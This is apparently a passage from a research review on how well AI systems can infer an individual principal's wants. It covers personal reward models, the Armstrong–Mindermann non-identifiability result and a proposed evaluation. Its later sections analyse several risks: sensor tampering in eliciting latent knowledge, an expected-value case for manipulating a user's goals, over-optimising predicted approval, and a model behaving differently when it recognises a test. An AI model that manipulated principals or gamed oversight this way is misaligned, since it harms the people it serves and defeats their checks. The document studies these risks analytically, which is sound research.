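In the product-review task, the personal reward models chose worse texts than a single model trained on everyone's data. Zhang and He attribute this to the quarter of users whose personal models gave nearly the same score to every text. In a headline-writing task, such uniform scores occurred mainly for users whose candidate texts were all about equally good, which left the model little to learn. But uniform scores can't fully explain the product-review result. The personal models still had a slightly higher average correlation than the general one (0.43 against 0.40), which should have produced a larger gain according to the formula.

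Zhang and He solved much of the problem by training each personal model to predict its own uncertainty as well as a score, which reduced the influence of examples it could not fit. These models beat the general one on all five tasks. They also improved with more data, and on headlines the correlation rose from 0.67 with a tenth of each user's data to 0.92 with all of it. The original personal models did not clearly improve when the researchers gave them up to eight times as many user-specific parameters. The study did not test whether a larger language model would help, because every reward model was built on the same 1.5-billion-parameter one.

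Users' inconsistent choices may also limit accuracy. If users pick the kind of reply they generally prefer only 70% of the time, P-GenRM's 66% accuracy is already close to the highest a model could reach. The PRISM test set excludes pairs with nearly equal ratings, where users would be most likely to reverse their choices, but estimating the limit would still require the same users to judge the same pairs twice.

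*PersRM-R1* comes closest to varying the number of examples and model size together. With three writing samples instead of one, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 gained between 0.7 and 3.8 points, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gained at most 0.3. Larger models might need fewer examples, but the difference could also arise because the two models come from different developers and Llama was already near 94%. The test also measured recognition of writing style rather than prediction of real choices. Zhang and colleagues did study real choices, but they compared two model sizes with the number of examples fixed, and varied the number of examples only for the smaller model.

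A better experiment would give several sizes of one model family 0, 3, 30 and 300 choices by the same users. If a lack of examples is the main limit, accuracy should keep rising with more choices at every size. If users are inconsistent, all the models should level off near the rate at which users repeat their own choices. If model capacity is the limit, small models should level off first, and larger ones should keep improving with more choices.

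## What accurate prediction shows about a particular principal

Studies of individual prediction have given models a two-hour interview, a few hundred survey answers or a handful of past choices. An assistant that worked for one principal for several years would have much more information, including messages, calendars, purchases and every draft the principal corrected or sent back. It could also ask the principal questions. The best case for expecting capable models to understand their principals combines these advantages with the trends in group-level prediction.

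On SimBench, models that score higher on difficult exams also predict groups' answers better, so more capable models should start with a better idea of people in general. A long record would then let them adjust that idea to one person. *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a great human adviser learns to read people over years of experience, whereas a deployed AI system has many orders of magnitude more data. If the data don't settle a question, the assistant can ask, and people often welcome such conversations. In the retirement programme Save More Tomorrow, 286 of 315 employees accepted a financial consultant's offer of help. On this view, predictions about individuals have been weak because the records were thin, and will improve.

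Drawing a conclusion about serving a principal from evidence of accurate prediction takes four steps: from groups to one person, from what that person does to what they want, from familiar decisions to new ones, and from having a prediction to acting on it. Better prediction helps most with the first step and least with the last.

### From groups to one person

A correct group-level forecast for each question leaves out how one person's answers go together. Suppose half of all people answer yes to each of two questions. The same people might say yes to both, so that one answer settles the other, or the two answers might be unrelated. To predict individuals, a model has to know which is the case, and it needs a record of the person. If *t* stands for a kind of person and *h* for the record, the forecast of an answer *y* is

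P(*y* | *h*) = Σ P(*y* | *t*) P(*t* | *h*)

where the sum runs over all kinds of people. In this formula, the record matters only because it changes the probability that the person is of each kind.

It takes more evidence to predict a principal with rare wishes correctly. Suppose 1% of principals want harsh criticism of their drafts, and they are ten times as likely as other principals to make a certain kind of remark. After one such remark, the probability that a principal wants harsh criticism is 9%. It rises to 50% after two independent remarks and 91% after three. Starting from 1% is correct and leads to the fewest mistakes across all principals, but those mistakes mainly affect the unusual ones.

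General knowledge about people can speed up this learning. In *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026), 450 people each made 20 choices about moral dilemmas, and another 449 chose between films. A language model had listed reasons for such choices and condensed them into ten dimensions, such as privacy for the dilemmas and emotional depth for the films. A preference model restricted to these dimensions predicted a person's other choices better than one restricted to ten random features of the text, by 8.1 percentage points on dilemmas and 6.8 on films. A stronger baseline, which used the ten features along which the options varied most, did about as well on films, so the language model's dimensions had a clear advantage only on dilemmas.

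A longer record helps only if it bears on the decision, as with the digital twins in the mega-study. Some deciding facts, such as a promise to a sister, have to be in the record because a model could not infer them from knowledge of the population. Still, these are all problems of prediction, and better models with more relevant records could plausibly overcome them.

### From behaviour to wants

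In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) imagine a smart pantry that learns what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner used to buy only small bags of Doritos because she finishes any bag in front of her. The pantry correctly predicts that she will eat more if it orders large bags, so it orders them, and she eats far more than she wants to.

Kleinberg and colleagues also describe an audit of Facebook in which the news feed ranked posts lower if they came from friends of another race or religion, although users said they valued those posts about equally. The ranking of suggested new friends, where people choose more deliberately, did not show this pattern. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that the feed had learned from automatic reactions that users would not endorse. But users may have preferred posts from their own group and been unwilling to admit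 it. In a laboratory experiment, time pressure seemed to increase the bias. This supports the first explanation, unless people's choices are more candid when they are hurried.

Even perfect prediction can leave the same ambiguity. Suppose Nora chooses crisps over fruit 27% of the time when she orders a snack for the week online, but 73% of the time in the evenings, when both are in her cupboard. The table gives two explanations. Each adds an error to the true value that crisps have for her relative to fruit, and the sigmoid function from the Bradley-Terry formula turns the total into a probability.

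| Explanation | True value of crisps over fruit | Error when ordering | Error at home | Crisps when ordering | Crisps at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt distorts her orders | +1 | −2 | 0 | 27% | 73% |
| Temptation distorts her evenings | −1 | 0 | +2 | 27% | 73% |

If guilt distorts her orders, a helpful assistant would add the crisps she leaves out, but if temptation distorts her choices in the evening, the assistant would instead help her keep crisps out of the house. Both explanations fit every choice equally well, so neither a larger model nor a longer list of these choices could be used to tell which is correct.

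Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They describe a person by a *reward function* *R*, which says how much the person values each action in each situation, and a *planner* *p*, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all the person's errors. The observer knows the person's *policy* π, meaning what the person would do in every situation, and looks for a pair with

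*p*(*R*) = π

For any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces π. An observer who knows π already predicts every action perfectly, so better prediction cannot help identify the reward function.

Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. A person who pursues *R* competently behaves exactly like one who wants the opposite, −*R*, and always acts against that goal, and the second description needs only a few extra symbols. Another very simple explanation is that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. These results assume a programming language that can express such changes briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue,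 but do not prove, that any explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than these absurd ones. They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, which behaviour alone cannot supply.

Christiano had reached a similar view in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He argues that even with a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and unlimited computing power to analyse it, nobody knows how to work out what the person wants. He expected ordinary progress in AI to produce good predictions of human behaviour, so he asked what would still be missing. A perfectly accurate model of a person lets a machine imitate that person, mistakes included, but to do better than the person, the machine needs a model of the mistakes. Christiano thinks simple models of mistakes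 are good enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

However, people do infer each other's goals and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share normative assumptions. A program can use such assumptions too. The one in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, by Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, infers goals even from failed attempts by assuming that people plan a little way ahead, act and then plan again. Language models may have picked up many more assumptions of this kind from their training text, in which people constantly describe choices as lapses, bargains or regrets. In the study of choices between gambles, models and people inferred similar preferences from a person's choices. Together, these points seem the best reply to the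 theorem. They make the missing assumptions look much easier to obtain, although they don't refute the theorem.

These inferences can still go wrong. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. People had chosen 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, as anyone indifferent between the currencies would, but the models favoured Tenits in their own later choices. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that the models treated people's choices as signs of a preference. However, they also told the models that people "tend to treat [the currencies] differently", which could have suggested a preference by itself, and both models are now old.

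Another reply is that Nora can talk. If she says she hates finding an empty crisp packet every morning, most people would conclude that temptation is the problem. Christiano's table already contains everything she would say, and guilt could explain her complaint as well as her orders. But explaining away every calm statement she makes would require an increasingly strange theory of her errors. An assistant could reasonably assume that considered statements usually reflect what people want, and it would often be right, but not always. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values change with the order of the questions and that people are partly blind to their own biases.

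Wojtowicz and colleagues measured how much language helps by showing some participants, after each choice, what the model would infer about their tastes and letting them correct it. Letting people accept or remove inferences raised accuracy by a further 4.5 points on moral dilemmas but made no significant difference on films (−0.7 points). Letting them choose a level for each taste, from "skip" to "love", added 2.3 points on dilemmas and 2.6 on films. The corrections helped most when the model had seen few choices. These gains are in predicting further choices, so they don't show that the corrections separated what people wanted from errors in their choices. On films, people also preferred the summaries based on accepted and removed inferences, though these didn't improve prediction. The summaries may have captured something that the choices missed, or people may have liked seeing their own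 corrections.

An assistant that asks only when it is unsure what someone will do may never ask the important question of what that person wants. If it predicts Nora's 27% and 73% exactly, her choices leave no unexplained pattern to prompt a question. For it to ask, it has to be uncertain about what she wants, even when it can predict what she will do.

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines when an observer needs to do more than watch. A simulated user repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the results, while the observer sees only the choices. Suppose the user goes to a restaurant where 40% of meals are good but remembers half of the bad ones as good. She then learns the same thing as a user with an accurate memory at a restaurant where 70% of meals are good (0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6). If she misremembers meals at every restaurant in the same way,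 the two users' choices follow identical patterns however long the observer watches.

Biechy and colleagues show that an observer who can make an option fail on purpose can detect *confirmation bias*, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes. After enough failures, an accurate user gives up on a favourite option, while a strongly biased user discounts them and keeps choosing it. The method can't detect the bias of a user who overlooks some successes but notices every failure, because that user reacts to the forced failures just as an accurate user would. A real assistant would have more evidence than this observer, since it could often see the results of a choice or ask about them. But asking helps only if the answers would differ depending on which explanation of the user's behaviour is correct.

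### From familiar decisions to new ones

Two explanations of a person's behavior can predict the same familiar decisions but different new ones. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and think from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and think from his confidence that he has the better hand. Seeing her play when she knew Bob's cards would help show which explanation is right, but a model tested only on hands like this one could predict her decision correctly every time with the wrong explanation.

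*Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* therefore proposes a stricter standard for inferring a hidden value. The inferred value should support good predictions in many different situations, including ones where somebody has intervened to change the causes. For an assistant, relevant changes would include its principal getting a new job, falling ill or suddenly becoming wealthier. The simulated respondents who repeated last year's answer about opening their windows failed a mild version of this test.

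A forecast of a decision the principal has never faced can't be compared with a recorded answer. Researchers can wait until the principal decides, but that is too late for an assistant that has to act first. The principal may also not have settled on an answer yet. Ludwig and colleagues give the example of a mother choosing a school, who may not fully understand her own preferences and may need help working them out. A forecast could then be wrong because the conversation changed what she wanted, or right because the assistant steered her towards the predicted answer.

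Testing is harder still when only the AI understands the consequences. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a system with a predictor, which predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a search for actions whose predicted results look good to people. Some of those actions could tamper with the cameras. The predictor may contain information about the tampering, but a person who sees only the images will approve.

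A model of a principal could have the same fault. Suppose an executive approves or rejects plans after reading a summary, and an AI system learns to predict her decisions. It could be predicting what she says after reading the summary, or what she would say if she understood everything the plan would do. These are the same for plans she fully understands, so we can't tell from her past decisions which one the system has learned. They differ when a plan would ruin a supplier and only the system can foresee it. The system may then correctly predict that she will approve the plan, even though carrying it out would be against her wishes.

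### From a prediction to an action

An accurate model of a person is equally useful for helping and for exploiting them, since a fraudster also needs to know what his victim wants, hopes and fears. The model's prediction score is the same in both cases. *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem* (2023), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI about an essay by the researcher Alex Turner, describes a common strategy in which developers express what people want in a training objective, train an AI system on it, and get the system to care only about that objective. Turner argues that each step contains either a serious and unnecessary difficulty or an unnecessary assumption. Because the steps are separate, expressing what people want perfectly would not be enough to make the system care about it.

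Herd's plan allows for this, because it treats directing a system's motivation as separate work. A high prediction score is not evidence that this work is done. A system can also fail to use a prediction without having a harmful aim, as when Llama 3 correctly predicted its partner's next move in rock-paper-scissors and still played badly. And if developers train a system to maximise predicted approval, over-optimisation will favour outputs whose predicted approval is too high.

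A further danger is that a system trying to satisfy a person's inferred preferences may be able to change the person. Armstrong and Mindermann show how uncertainty about which goals count can make manipulation attractive. Suppose the best ordinary help is worth 10 points by Nora's present goals. The system could instead manipulate her into having goals that are very easy to satisfy, worth 1,000 points by the new goals and 5 by her present ones. If it assigns a 1% probability to the new goals being the ones that count, manipulation has an expected value of 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 5, or about 15 points, which is more than ordinary help provides. Manipulation would also make her easier to predict, so the harm could increase prediction accuracy.

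### A test of modelling a principal

*Construct validity* is the extent to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities they cannot observe directly, such as personality traits. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applies it to language models, whose benchmark scores researchers often treat as capabilities. Kearns found that standard statistical methods for extracting capabilities from many benchmark scores tended to recover little more than model size. A test of how well models understand a particular principal could have the same problem, because larger models might score higher by reading the questions better or knowing more about people in general. The test therefore has to isolate what a model gains from knowing about that principal.

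Such a test would follow each participant through many real decisions. Suppose a model's forecasts with and without the person's record differ on 30% of yes-or-no decisions, and the forecast with the record is right two thirds of the time when they differ. The record then raises accuracy by 10 points. With 100 decisions, this gain is 1.8 times the standard error expected if the record made no difference, which is not quite convincing for one person. With 200 decisions, it is 2.6 times. Averaging over many participants would require fewer decisions from each but could hide the people whom the models predict poorly.

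The decisions would have to arise after the record ends and after the models finish training, and some should be of a kind the person has never faced. Researchers would remove any that the record already answers. They should also match the options for length, tone and similar features when these are irrelevant to the decision. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that preference models contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons designed to isolate such features. The features correlated at +0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with people's.

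For each decision, the model would predict what the person will choose and what they will endorse on later reflection. Ludwig and colleagues define the reflective choice as the one a person would make after carefully considering all the information available at the time. When participants review a decision, they should therefore see relevant facts and arguments they overlooked, but not how things turned out, since a sensible choice can have an unlucky result. To check that an answer is settled, Ludwig and colleagues suggest presenting the decision again in a different way to a random sample of participants. Stability is imperfect evidence, because someone with strong confirmation bias may also give the same answer every time.

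The decisions that people reverse on reflection are the most informative. Suppose a participant makes 200 decisions and later reverses 30. A model that predicts all her original choices but no reversals matches 170 of her 200 reflective answers, or 85%. A second model predicts 40 reversals, of which 20 happen. It is correct on 20 of the 30 reversed decisions and 150 of the other 170, which is also 85% overall. Only the second model identifies any of her mistakes, so researchers would need to report correct and false predictions of reversals separately.

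The main baseline would be the same model with no information about the person, so that its predictions rely only on patterns in the population. A second comparison would give the model a stranger's record of the same length, to check whether a long prompt changes its answers regardless of content. Researchers would repeat these tests with several sizes of one model family, trained on the same text. If accuracy rose from 60% to 70% without the person's record and from 65% to 75% with it, the larger model would be better at predicting people but no better at using the record. If the record improved accuracy more in larger models, especially for reflective answers and unfamiliar decisions, that would support the claim about principals.

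For some decisions, the model should have information about a harmless consequence that the participant learns of only at the review. These decisions would show whether the model can distinguish what she will approve from what she would approve if she knew of the consequence. This test covers only consequences that a person can understand once they are explained. Researchers could also let the model act for her on minor matters and count how often it does something it had forecast she would reject. A low count would be some evidence that the model acts on its forecasts, although a model that recognised the test might behave differently elsewhere.

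The test itself makes a normative assumption, that people's reflective answers are closer to what they want than their first choices are. Researchers could check how stable those answers are by varying the length of the review, who conducts it and the order of the arguments. If a participant's reflective answers depended heavily on these details, she would have no stable answers for the model to predict, and a low score would not show that the model was wrong about what she wants.
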